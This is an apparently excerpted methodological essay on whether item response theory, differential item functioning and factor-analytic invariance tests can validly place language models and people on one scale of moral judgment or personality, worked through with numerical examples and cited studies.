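Repeated runs do let researchers test whether a single ability explains the differences between language models, a check that is impossible with people. A person who sees the same dilemma twenty times will remember it, so only their first answer is useful. Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a language model can start afresh each time, which lets researchers estimate its chance of success on each item directly. If one model reliably beats another on some items and reliably loses to it on others, no single ability can explain both results, whatever the shape of the curves.

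P, the probability of a correct answer, can stand for different things in people and language models. Among people of a given ability, a 70% chance may mean that 70 out of 100 are sure of the correct answer and 30 are sure of the wrong one. For a language model, it means that the same system answers correctly in 70% of its runs. The formula doesn't distinguish these cases, but a person who firmly disagrees with the answer key is very different from a system that changes its verdict from run to run.

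A language model's measured ability also depends on how researchers collect its answers. When Takayama and Shimizu combined records from two public evaluations of the MMLU exam, they found systematic shifts in ability between the two ways of running it. A model's θ therefore describes it under one set of testing conditions, and comparing it with a person's θ requires deciding which conditions are fair.

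### Related models and lopsided samples

Different language models aren't fully independent respondents either. Developers release many versions of the same system, and different companies train on much of the same text. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 language models, 36 of them from Alibaba. If those 36 had all learned the same wrong answer to an item, the item would look harder than it is for language models generally, and the usual standard errors would be too small.

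Small samples also make the estimates unstable. An item that perfectly separates the language models tested has no finite best estimate of discrimination, because a steeper curve always fits better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into random halves and picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. Adding a prior, an assumption that extreme values are unlikely, raised this to 68%. Researchers who weight moral items by discrimination need the same check, because chance may otherwise determine which scenarios count most.

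The spread of abilities in a sample can also mislead. Statistical software often assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, and Takayama and Shimizu cite simulations in which departures from it made item response models of AI less reliable. A sample of weak older language models and strong newer ones could form two clusters instead. Suppose half the language models have a 30% chance of success on every item and half have a 90% chance, and that items are uncorrelated within each half. Any two items will then have a correlation of 0.375 in the combined sample, and the test will seem to measure a single ability, even though the correlation only reflects which half each language model belongs to.

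Pooling people with language models can create the same illusion. If the models do much better overall, group membership alone will make the items correlate. A good fit in the pooled sample is therefore weak evidence of a common ability unless the items also correlate within each group.

### Why high scores locate ability poorly

An item is most informative when the respondent could easily get it right or wrong. The two-parameter model expresses this as the item's information:

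I = a²P(1 − P)

An item with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25 units of information when P is 50%, but less than 0.05 when P is 95%. The standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the items' total information.

The woman and the language model each answered 45 of 50 scenarios correctly. If every scenario has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, each has an estimated ability of 2.2 with a standard error of 0.47. The 95% interval is about 1.3 to 3.1, which corresponds to expected scores of 78% to 96%, so their true abilities could differ considerably even on a test that works identically for both. One more correct answer raises the estimate by 0.08 for someone who had 25 right, but by 0.71 for someone who had 48. For a perfect score, the estimate is infinite unless a prior keeps it finite.

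*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an advantage that the method spreads out high scores. On one test of 1,000 items, 67 of 77 language models behaved safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities (θ) ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Scores of 95.7% and 99.9%, or 43 failures and one, were nearly five units apart. That difference is real, but the best language model's exact position depends on its single failure. If the items were equally difficult with a discrimination of 1, a second failure would lower its θ by about 0.7, so rankings at the very top are not very reliable. Harder items would do more to separate those language models than a better formula.

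### Is there a single scale even among people?

Before placing language models on a human scale of moral judgment, researchers need evidence that people fit on one. In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) looked for common traits behind people's moral choices. They had created dilemmas by pairing everyday acts at random and asking which was less ethical. One dilemma paired telling a mother and grandmother to keep a toddler quiet in a library with putting parsley on a roommate's eggs. For the trait analysis, 1,000 additional people judged 20 of these dilemmas.

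Lourie and colleagues used a statistical model close to the two-parameter model, but it allowed several traits, and an item's discrimination on a trait could be negative. They compared it with a baseline that treated each person's answers as unrelated to one another. They measured fit by deviance, which is larger when a statistical model makes the observed answers less probable. The traits explained little of the baseline's deviance.

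There was no answer key, so the traits were differences of outlook, not ability. Scoring the answers against the majority view would only have swapped the labels "1" and "0" on some items and reversed the sign of those items' discriminations, leaving the fit unchanged. A single ability to match the majority therefore couldn't have explained the answers better than the best one-trait model did.

The result is weaker evidence against a common scale than it first appears. Deviance measures how far a model is from one that reproduces every pattern of answers in the sample, and twenty two-way choices allow more than a million patterns. Even if a single trait produced all the answers, the true model would explain only about a seventh of the deviance, by a rough calculation that assumes each item has a discrimination of 1 and evenly split opinion. Lourie and colleagues also suggest that random pairing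 made the choices harder, because the acts often came from unrelated situations and neither was clearly worse. Better dilemmas might show more structure, but a test maker can't assume that they would.

### What researchers have fitted

*Psychometric Alignment* compared people with language models by fitting the Rasch model to each group separately and correlating the two sets of item difficulties. This avoids having to join the scales, since a correlation doesn't depend on their zero points or unit sizes. In simulations with 50 items and 200 respondents per group, the correlation was about 0.95 when all items worked the same way in both groups, and 0.81 when ten of them did not.

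He-Yueya and colleagues gave 50 school mathematics questions to ten open language models. Each answered every question 15 times, producing 150 sets of answers to compare with those of 150 pupils. Question difficulties estimated from different samples of pupils had a correlation of 0.93, but those estimated from the language models matched the pupils' poorly. Part of the mismatch may reflect the small and peculiar sample of only ten language models. Asking language models to answer as particular pupils raised the correlation to at most 0.58. On a vocabulary task, GPT-3.5's answers under one such prompt varied too little for the researchers to fit the Rasch model.

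These systems are old, and newer ones can imitate pupils much better. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, used 15 fraction problems that 536 pupils had answered. When Gemini 3.0 Flash predicted a typical pupil's answers, the rank correlation between its item difficulties and the pupils' was 0.24. The researchers then told it which of five skills, such as borrowing from a whole number, each imaginary pupil had mastered. The correlation rose to 0.86, and to 0.90 when the mix of skills matched that of the real pupils.

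The prompt behind this high correlation told Gemini which skills to lack, so the result shows that Gemini can predict how those gaps affect a pupil's answers. It doesn't show that Gemini finds fractions hard in the way pupils do. A language model playing someone with poor moral judgment might likewise reproduce that person's mistakes. A correlation also ignores differences in level. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier case in which GPT-3.5 ordered the items much as people did, with a correlation of 0.83, but was typically off by 1.9 units on items whose difficulties ran only from −2 to 2.

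The closest work to moral testing uses safety tests, in which a "correct" response usually means refusing a harmful request. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the two-parameter model to six such tests with between 29 and 82 language models each, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted it to eight. The second study also shows how a single ability can fail to describe performance. Language models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that merely look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Factor models with three abilities also fit better than those with one. Moral tests could contain a similar conflict if language models that readily condemn wrong acts also condemn innocent ones.

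Neither safety study included people. No published item response model of ethics items seems to include both people and language models as respondents, although researchers have put the two on one scale for other kinds of tests. Claims that a language model has more moral judgment ability than most people therefore rest on raw scores.

### What a fitted θ adds to a raw score

Item response theory has advantages over raw accuracy because it can compare respondents who answered different items, give more weight to informative items and show how uncertain each estimate is. *fl-IRT-ing with Psychometrics to Improve NLP Bias Measurement* (2024) similarly argues that, for tests of social bias, its preferred estimates use more information than a count of biased responses.

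Item response theory also helps to find faulty questions. If the Rasch model holds, respondents who get an item right should tend to have higher totals. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a project that used this rule and related ones to flag suspicious items in nine tests for language models. In the best case, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious items were invalid, for reasons such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. On a moral test, though, an item may break the rule because the most capable respondents reject a mistaken consensus, so experts would need to read the flagged items before removing them.

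For ranking language models, estimating ability (θ) can add little to the raw score. Spagliardi and colleagues found rank correlations of at least 0.97 between the two in the six safety tests. They also warn that the item parameters depend on which language models were tested and aren't fixed properties of the items, which counts against applying them to people.

The more basic objection is that a fitted θ doesn't show what the respondents have in common. If language models only report common opinion, clear cases would still be easy and disputed cases hard for both people and models. The two-parameter model might fit the pooled answers well, with similar item parameters in each group, even if θ measured something different in each. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about a coding test whose answers were available online, noting that the scores could form a good scale of memorization.

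A defender can reply that, unlike a percentage score, item response theory makes predictions that could fail. A researcher could estimate the item parameters from people alone, use some of the items to place a language model on that scale, and predict how often it should succeed on each of the others. If the model had an ability of 2 but failed in most runs on items that people of that ability nearly always get right, that would cast doubt on the common scale. Success would be the strongest evidence for the scale on items where common opinion conflicts with the relevant facts.

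## Do single items work differently for people and models?

Researchers who fit the same item response model to people and language models together assume that each item is equally hard for both. They can test this assumption item by item. An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) if respondents of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly.

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people and models of equal ability have different chances of getting it right. Average scores can also differ without DIF, if one group has more ability than the other. Suppose people and models both have a 60% chance of getting an item right if their ability is low and a 90% chance if it is high. If 80 out of 100 people but only 20 out of 100 models have low ability, and the rest have high ability, we would expect 66% of the people and 84% of the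 models to get the item right, an 18-point gap that comes entirely from ability.

In *Checking Equity*, a tutorial for people who write biology tests, Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues (2017) show that a gap in total scores and DIF can each occur without the other. On a 20-question test about how the body keeps its internal state steady, men averaged 12.7 and women 11.9, yet no question showed DIF. They then created artificial data in which 1,000 men and 1,000 women had exactly the same distribution of total scores, although two questions worked differently for men and women. Likewise, a model's score could equal the human average even if some items work differently for models than for people.

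### One moral item, step by step

An item on the fifty-scenario test that the woman and the model took might describe someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport but cancels because her father has had a stroke. According to the answer key, canceling would not be wrong.

A researcher wants to know whether this item is harder for models than for people of the same ability. Nobody can observe ability, so the researcher uses the rest score, which is the number of correct answers on the other 49 scenarios. Suppose that 200 people and 40 model runs fall into two levels:

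| Rest score | People correct | Model runs correct | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 of 100 | 8 of 20 | 2.25 |
| High | 90 of 100 | 15 of 20 | 3.00 |

The odds of success are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. At low scores they are 60/40 = 1.5 for people and 8/12 = 0.67 for models, so people's odds are 2.25 times as high.

The Mantel-Haenszel method, which dates from 1959, combines the levels into one odds ratio. At each level, let A and B be the numbers of people who answered correctly and wrongly, C and D the same numbers for model runs, and N the total. The common odds ratio is

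α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N)

For this item, the numerator is 60 × 12/120 + 90 × 5/120 = 9.75 and the denominator is 40 × 8/120 + 10 × 15/120 = 3.92, so α ≈ 2.5. A value of 1 would mean no DIF. People have about 2.5 times the odds of success of equally able models.

To see whether chance could explain this, the researcher calculates how many people would have answered correctly if being a person or a model made no difference. At low scores, 68 of the 120 respondents were right, so the 100 people among them should have given about 56.7 correct answers. At high scores, people should have given 87.5. The expected total is 144.2, but people actually gave 150 correct answers. The Mantel-Haenszel test converts this difference into a chi-square statistic of 4.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.03.

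A common rule treats odds ratios below 1.5 (in either direction) as negligible, those from 1.5 to 2 as moderate and those of 2 or more as large. By that rule, this effect is large. Martinková and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which a large effect must also be significantly bigger than a minimum odds ratio of about 1.5. The 95% interval here runs from about 1.2 to 5.4, so the item would count as only moderate under that version. The interval also treats the 40 model runs as independent respondents. If they all came from one model, the real uncertainty would be much greater.

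### When the gap depends on ability

Logistic regression can show whether the gap changes with ability. It predicts the logarithm of the odds from the rest score R, the group G (0 for people, 1 for models) and their product:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

The researcher fits the equation three times, first with R alone, then with G added, then with the product added, and checks whether each addition improves the fit by more than chance would. If adding G improves the fit but adding the product doesn't, the item has uniform DIF, meaning the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every level of ability. If adding the product improves the fit, the DIF is non-uniform.

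With low scores coded as 0 and high scores as 1, β₂ for the airport item is −0.81 and β₃ is −0.29. The standard error of β₃ is 0.79, so there is no evidence of non-uniform DIF in these data. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points at low scores to 15 at high scores, even though the odds ratio rises from 2.25 to 3. Researchers therefore need to say which scale they are using when they report that a gap grows or shrinks.

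The Mantel-Haenszel method can miss non-uniform DIF completely. Suppose that 40 of 100 low-scoring people and 60 of 100 high-scoring people answer an item correctly, compared with 12 of 20 low-scoring model runs and 8 of 20 high-scoring ones. The common odds ratio is exactly 1, because the models' advantage at low scores cancels their disadvantage at high scores. Logistic regression would detect the difference. On a moral test, this could happen if the answer key recorded a mistaken consensus that only the most capable models rejected.

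Both methods work only if the rest score is accurate. Suppose a model understands the scenarios as well as people who get 30 right, but has seen some of the answers online and gets 38. The researcher will compare it with people who get 38, and it will look worse than they do on any item whose answer it hasn't seen. A fair item will then seem biased against models. Researchers often try to purify the score by removing suspicious items and recalculating it. Wallin and Huang (2026) point out in *Differential Item Functioning*, a review of these methods, that this works only if the remaining items are free of DIF.

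### Students and chatbots on a chemistry test

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) say their work is the first to apply DIF analysis to chatbots' test answers. They used a chemistry test with 22 multiple-choice questions, which 931 high school students had taken, and the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which more than 4,800 people had taken.

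The researchers uploaded each test as a PDF to six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked for a list of answers. Twenty runs per chatbot gave 120 sets of answers. After adjusting the samples to about one chatbot run for every ten people, they removed people whose rest scores fell outside the chatbots' range and applied both methods. An item counted as working differently only if the difference was statistically significant and reached a minimum effect size.

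The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 exam questions as working differently for people and chatbots. Logistic regression flagged ten questions on each test, all of which Mantel-Haenszel had also flagged. But for all 20 questions, the published tables show the two methods giving opposite results on whether the question favours people or chatbots.

The raw results from the chemistry test help show which direction is right. On all ten questions that logistic regression flagged, the group it favoured also had the higher share of correct answers. On all 17 questions that the Mantel-Haenszel method flagged, the group it favoured had the lower share. Matching on ability can reverse a raw gap, but the two groups had similar averages on this test, about 71% for students and 76% for chatbots, and some of the gaps exceeded 40 points. Zeinfeld and colleagues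 attribute the disagreement to noise in the Mantel-Haenszel method, but noise would make the two methods disagree only some of the time, and here they disagree every time. The Mantel-Haenszel labels are probably reversed, so the directions below come from logistic regression.

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbot runs correct | What the experts thought it demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
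| 12 | 56.3% | 86.5% | Knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms |
| 16 | 42.9% | 91.7% | Keeping track of a concentration through several steps |
| 17 | 48.4% | 97.9% | Applying conservation of matter to the whole system |
| 19 | 37.4% | 80.2% | Assigning oxidation states by rule |
| 6 | 91.8% | 47.9% | Reading diagrams of particles in solution |
| 7 | 96.8% | 66.7% | Reading diagrams of particles in solution |
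| 14 | 82.7% | 45.8% | Careful reading and a long calculation |
| 15 | 78.3% | 36.5% | Seeing what a phrase in the question implies |

Two chemistry experts studied the flagged questions separately, then agreed that chatbots did better where a formal rule gives the answer and a common misconception misleads students. They also agreed that students did better on questions that depended on pictures, on the implications of the wording or on a long chain of calculation. This is plausible, but the experts knew beforehand which group each question favoured, and they didn't study the unflagged questions, some of which may also contain diagrams or long calculations.

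To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of 60 people and repeated the analysis 50 times for each test. Since both groups now consisted of people, any flag was an error. Logistic regression never flagged an exam question, but it wrongly flagged chemistry questions 5, 9 and 10 in more than 10% of runs. Students who did well on the rest of the test were hardly more likely than others to get those three right. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend using logistic regression only on items whose correlation with the rest score is at least 0.2. That removes question 5, one of the ten that logistic regression had flagged.

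The Mantel-Haenszel test wrongly flagged many questions once or twice, and a few four or five times. Even a test that works properly at the 5% level should wrongly flag an item two or three times in 50, though Zeinfeld and colleagues treat these errors as a weakness of the method.

These placebo tests leave out an important source of error. Each fake group contained 60 different people, but the chatbot group consisted of six systems answering 20 times each. A closer imitation would copy the answers of six students ten times each. The quirks of those six students could easily make many questions seem to work differently for the whole group. The flagged questions are therefore better evidence about these six chatbots than about chatbots in general.

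Every chatbot run got Question 20 right, compared with 55% of students, yet neither method flagged it. This may be because a group that makes no mistakes has infinite odds of success, and the usual estimates then break down. Moral tests are likely to have the same problem, because models make few mistakes on clear-cut moral scenarios. These methods could therefore mishandle some of the items on which models differ most from people.

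### What a flagged item means

Differential item functioning (DIF) usually means that an item requires a second ability on which the groups differ. Whether the item is unfair depends on whether the test is meant to measure that ability. Martinková and colleagues describe an entrance exam for a Czech medical school on which women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. Content experts thought this was because women there spent more time with children. The faculty kept the question because doctors need to know about childhood illnesses.

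Moral items require the same kind of decision. An item about whether a nurse may break a confidence might require knowledge of medical law, and models have been trained on more legal text than most people have read. Their advantage is real ability if knowing the law is part of judging such cases well. But if the test is meant to measure judgment once the facts are known, the item should state the law.

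Items can also work differently when the same respondents answer in another language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language models' answers in English with their answers in other languages. On the MMLU exam, an average of 31.8% of items showed significant DIF, and in Swahili 69% did. Across MMLU and a set of mathematics problems, the average shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. A comparison between models and people that uses only English items may therefore give different results in Swahili.

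### The difference that DIF tests cannot see

All these methods detect items that stand out from the others, so they would miss a difference between people and models that was the same size on every item.

The algebra is short. In the two-parameter model, a respondent's chance of success depends on a(θ − b), where θ is ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Suppose every item is harder for models by the same amount c. Then

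a(θ − (b + c)) = a((θ − c) − b)

The left side describes models of ability θ facing harder items than people do, and the right side describes models whose ability is lower by c facing the same items as people. Both descriptions give the same probability for every answer, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

The same holds if c is negative, meaning the items are easier for models. Suppose each of the fifty scenarios is 1.5 units easier for a model because the model knows how people usually answer such questions. A person with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item with a difficulty of 0. A model with the same moral ability has a 92% chance, the same as a person with an ability of 2.5. A researcher using DIF analysis would find no faulty items and would conclude that the model had much better moral judgment than the person.

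Researchers get around this by assuming that one item, the anchor, is equally hard for both groups, which fixes c. But the assumption has to come from outside the data, and a bad anchor distorts the other estimates. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five items. Three work identically in both groups, and the other two are easier for the second group by 0.6 and 0.8 logits (a logit is a unit on the logarithmic scale of odds). If the researcher mistakenly uses the last item as the anchor, the figures become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The last item then appears equally hard for both groups, and the three fair ones seem biased against the second group. That group's average ability also appears to be 0.8 logits higher, which offsets the changes in the item figures and leaves the predicted answers the same.

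When nobody knows which items are fair, statisticians can assume that most of them are. In *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) choose the shift that minimizes the total size of the DIF effects. In Wallin and Huang's example, the total is 1.4 with no shift and 2.6 with the wrong anchor, so the rule correctly picks no shift. It would fail if the effects were 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, because treating the last three items as fair gives a total of 1.6, against 2.4 for the true effects. The rule would then wrongly flag the two fair items as unfair.

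It is often reasonable to assume that most items are fair when comparing groups of people, because the test's writers meant the items for all of them and experts have usually removed the worst ones. The assumption has much less support when comparing people with language models. Logistic regression flagged nearly half of the chemistry questions, and it could only detect how questions differed from the rest of the test.

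Without anchors, researchers can establish only how items differ relative to one another. If, for people, a scenario about theft is one logit harder than a scenario about lying, but for models it is two logits harder, then at least one of the scenarios works differently for the two groups, whatever the overall shift, though the data don't show which one.

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, estimated item difficulties from 6,245 Korean adults, who had rated how well they could do tasks such as sending a file or scanning for malware. They then had a language model answer as 1,300 imaginary people. Malware scanning was the hardest task for the real adults. In the model's answers, it was 5.6 logits harder than the average task on computers and 8.7 logits harder on phones. These gaps are three to four times the entire range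 of difficulties among the real adults.

Part of that distance may come from the unit of measurement, because the model's answers were more predictable than people's, which stretches the logit scale. When items can differ between groups in discrimination as well as difficulty, researchers need anchors to fix both the scale's unit and its zero point.

Evidence from outside the test can also decide between explanations that fit the scores equally well. Martinková and colleagues describe a study in which researchers interviewed fifth graders in Massachusetts about the science behind six test questions. On five of the questions, children from poor households and those still learning English were more likely to answer incorrectly, even when the interviews had shown that they understood the science. The interviews measured ability without relying on the test's other questions. A comparable study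 of moral judgment would need a way to assess models and people without using the same kind of scenario, and researchers would have to agree that it measured the right thing.

### The precedent in moral testing

Psychologists have checked at least one moral test, the behavioral Defining Issues Test, for differential item functioning (DIF) between groups of people. Han gave ChatGPT this test, which is a simplified version of the original Defining Issues Test. It has eight items for each of three dilemmas, and each item offers three reasons, one of them postconventional. DIF analysis is easier on this version because its P-score counts single choices, while the original test scores rankings.

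*Measuring moral reasoning using moral dilemmas* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2019) compared men and women among 353 American students and found that no item favoured either sex. Only 81 of the students were men, so the study could have missed moderate differences.

In *Validating the behavioral Defining Issues Test*, Han (2023) compared more than 1,300 students at a public university in the southern United States by gender, across four political groups and across five religious groups. Women made up 85% of the sample. Critics had long argued that the test favours men and liberals. Defenders had mostly replied by comparing average scores, which can't show whether the items are biased.

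Han tested measurement invariance for the test as a whole by requiring the statistical model to use more and more of the same values in every group. The model still fitted, and a standard index of fit, which has a maximum of 1, never fell by more than 0.009 when he added a requirement. He also used logistic regression to look for DIF in each item. Several differences were statistically significant, as even trivial ones can be in a sample this large, but all were below his thresholds for practical importance.

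Han concludes that the test isn't biased toward any of these groups. His results are evidence against the criticism that particular items, such as those about a student newspaper, appeal to liberals more than other items do. But the critics' main objection is that postconventional reasoning is itself a liberal outlook. That could shift all the postconventional items equally, and Han's methods can't detect a uniform shift. If every postconventional reason appealed to Democrats half a logit more than to Republicans with equally mature moral reasoning, the items would keep the same relative difficulties. Han's tests would find no bias, and Democrats' estimated moral development would be half a logit higher.

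The same problem would affect a comparison between people and models. If later training has taught models to prefer talk of rights and principles, that preference would probably make all 24 postconventional reasons more attractive to a model, and much of the effect would look like greater moral maturity.

### What exists for people and models on moral items

Nobody appears to have published a differential item functioning (DIF) study that compares people with language models on moral items. Several studies compare the two item by item, but they don't match respondents on ability.

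*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares the share of people who call an action acceptable with the share of a model's answers that do. If 70% of people and 95% of a model's answers accept a lie, the gap is 25 points. This raw difference in opinion could come as easily from a general tendency to approve of actions as from something specific to lying.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked 374 Americans and four language models to rate how ethical various acts were, from −4 to 4. They used 30 scenarios from earlier studies and a slightly reworded version of each that had a different meaning. People's average rating for campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners was 2.6, but it was −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. The models' ratings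 correlated with people's at 0.97 or more across the original scenarios, but at between 0.46 and 0.64 across the reworded ones.

The differences on these items are striking, and a test that included both versions of each item would probably show DIF. But the ratings had no answer key, so they can't be used to match respondents on ability, as a DIF analysis requires. The models were also small or old by current standards, and newer ones may be more sensitive to the changed words.

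In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) come closer to a DIF analysis, on a subject that is at least morally loaded. They had nine language models rate social media comments using a ten-question hate speech survey that more than 11,000 people had already used. They fixed each question's difficulty and each comment's hatefulness at the values estimated from people. They then estimated how readily each model rated comments as hateful in general, and added a term for each question-model pair to capture any remaining difference.

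Of the 90 terms, 30 were significant. About nine would be expected by chance if the 30 include every result marked in the paper, starting from p < 0.1. The pattern is more convincing than the count, because all nine models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their answers to the other questions would predict. They were also generally less likely than those answers would predict to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest, from reading the largest disagreements, that models interpret the severe questions more literally. Because the comments had no correct ratings, these results concern how models use the questions, not how good their moral judgment is. The estimates are also relative, so a model that rated comments as more hateful than people do on every question would just get a different overall value.

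A proper DIF study of moral judgment would need each respondent's answer to every item, from both people and models. Some of the human data is available because Han has published his. However, his items include the Heinz dilemma, which will have appeared many times in any current model's training text. New scenarios would be better, and some should be difficult enough that models often fail. Otherwise, too few people and models would have similar enough scores to be matched.

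Testing more models improves precision more than testing more people. In the airport example, the log odds ratio has a standard error of 0.39. Four times as many people would reduce it only to 0.35, while four times as many models would reduce it to 0.25. The added models would have to be separate systems, preferably from many developers, rather than further runs of the same ones.

The researchers would also have to choose their anchor items in advance and defend the choice. They might use scenarios where common opinion, expert opinion and the stated facts all support the same answer, and then test scenarios where common opinion conflicts with the facts. If models mostly report common opinion, they should find the second kind harder than people who did equally well on the anchors. That result would be good evidence that the two kinds of item draw on different abilities in models. Finding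 no difference would not exclude a shift common to all the items, but it would rule out one way a model could score well without judging the cases itself.

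## Do the answers have the same internal structure?

Researchers who test for differential item functioning look for items that stand out from the rest. Factor analysis uses the correlations among all the answers to work out how many traits lie behind them and which items reflect each trait. If people's answers about harm and loyalty reflected two separate traits, while language models' answers to both reflected one general readiness to condemn, the same total score would mean different things in the two groups.

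### The factor model

A factor model treats the answer to each item as a straight-line function of a latent trait:

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a respondent's answer, such as a rating from 1 to 5 of how wrong an act is, and η (eta) is the trait, which item response theory writes as θ. The loading λ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer.

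Nobody can observe η, but the loadings determine how strongly the answers correlate. If the trait and the answers all have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are unrelated, two items with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 should have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. In confirmatory factor analysis, a researcher proposes which items share a trait and checks how closely the real correlations match the predicted ones. A common measure of the match is the comparative fit index, which has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

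Measurement invariance, as Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, means that respondents with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers test it in steps, each adding a requirement to the one before:

| Level | What must match between the groups | What researchers can then compare |
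|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | The broad structure of the answers |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | The spread of the errors | How precisely the items measure the trait |

A claim that language models have more of a trait than people on average needs equal intercepts. A group's average answer to an item is τ + λκ, where κ is the group's average level of the trait. Suppose three items have loadings of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 in both groups. People average 3 on every item, and their κ is 0, so their intercepts are all 3. Language models average 3.5 on every item. Any of these explanations fits:

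| Models' average trait | Models' intercepts on the three items |
|---|---|
| −1 | 4.5, 4.3, 4.0 |
| 0 | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.25 |
| 1 | 2.5, 2.7, 3.0 |

The models could have much less of the trait than people, the same amount or much more. If the intercepts were equal, the gaps between the groups would be proportional to the loadings, for example 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. Here all three gaps are 0.5, so at least some intercepts differ, and the averages can't show which row is true. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore treats such comparisons as uninterpretable until researchers establish scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ratings with a few fixed options. Even proportional gaps wouldn't prove that the intercepts are equal, because factor models, like DIF tests, can't detect a shift that affects every item in proportion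 to its loading.

### The structure of moral answers in people

To match the internal structure of human answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a group of language models would have to reproduce the correlations among its five foundations. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports these correlations for 1,282 Norwegians. Care and fairness correlated at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and sanctity correlated with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the two clusters were only 0.08 to 0.37, so a person's concern about harm only weakly predicts their respect for authority.

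The score for each foundation is the sum of six ratings, so a language model that tends to give high ratings whatever the question will score highly on all five foundations. If language models differ mainly in this tendency, the five scores will correlate strongly across models, and the two clusters will disappear.

Nobody appears to have published a full test of invariance between people and language models on a moral judgment test with an answer key. Such a study should be feasible, since Han's factor model of the behavioral Defining Issues Test held across groups of American students. Most of the evidence on structure comes from personality questionnaires.

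### Agreeing with an item and its opposite

Many personality questionnaires include reverse-keyed items. "I worry about things" counts toward neuroticism and "I keep my cool" counts against it, so agreeing with both suggests a habit of agreeing. Sühr and colleagues gave a 50-item questionnaire to three language models and compared them with about a million people. They reversed the scores on the reverse-keyed items and measured how much higher each respondent scored on the ordinary items. The average difference was close to zero for people, but 1.5 points on a five-point scale for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's difference was 0.6 points, which was larger than for 89% of people but still within the normal human range.

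They also had each model answer a 60-item questionnaire as 100 different characters. People's answers form five blocks, one for each of the Big Five personality traits, but no model's answers did. The simplest factor model fitted GPT-4's answers about as well as people's (0.78 against 0.79). When the factor model included three facets per trait, as the questionnaire's design intends, the fit rose to 0.90 for people and fell to 0.55 for GPT-4. Llama 2's answers had a higher reliability than people's (0.94 against 0.87) but fitted the faceted model badly. Because no language model's answers fitted acceptably, the researchers had no basis for comparing loadings or intercepts between people and language models.

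Those models date from 2023. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, and compared them with 20,993 people on a 300-item questionnaire. They assumed that each respondent has a trait η and a response bias b, which raises or lowers every answer regardless of content. If m is the midpoint of the scale, the average answers to the forward-keyed items (F) and the reverse-keyed items (R) should be

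F = η + b

R = 2m − η + b

The trait level is the midpoint m plus half of F − R, and the bias is the average of F and R, minus m. For example, a model that averages 4.0 on forward items and 3.6 on reverse items of a five-point scale has a trait level of 3.2 and a bias of 0.8. Someone who looked only at the forward items would think the model was very neurotic.

The trait moves F and R in opposite directions, while bias moves them in the same direction. The correlation ρ between F and R across respondents will therefore be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Under this model, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences. Across the five traits, ρ was between −0.69 and −0.82 in people and between 0.61 and 0.81 in language models, so bias explained 9% to 16% of the differences between people and 81% to 90% of the differences between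 models.

A share that high could partly reflect developers training their models towards similar personalities, which would leave little variation in the traits. But the biases were also large in absolute terms. The ten proprietary models had about the same bias as a typical person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Many smaller open models had more, and five gave the same answer to every item.

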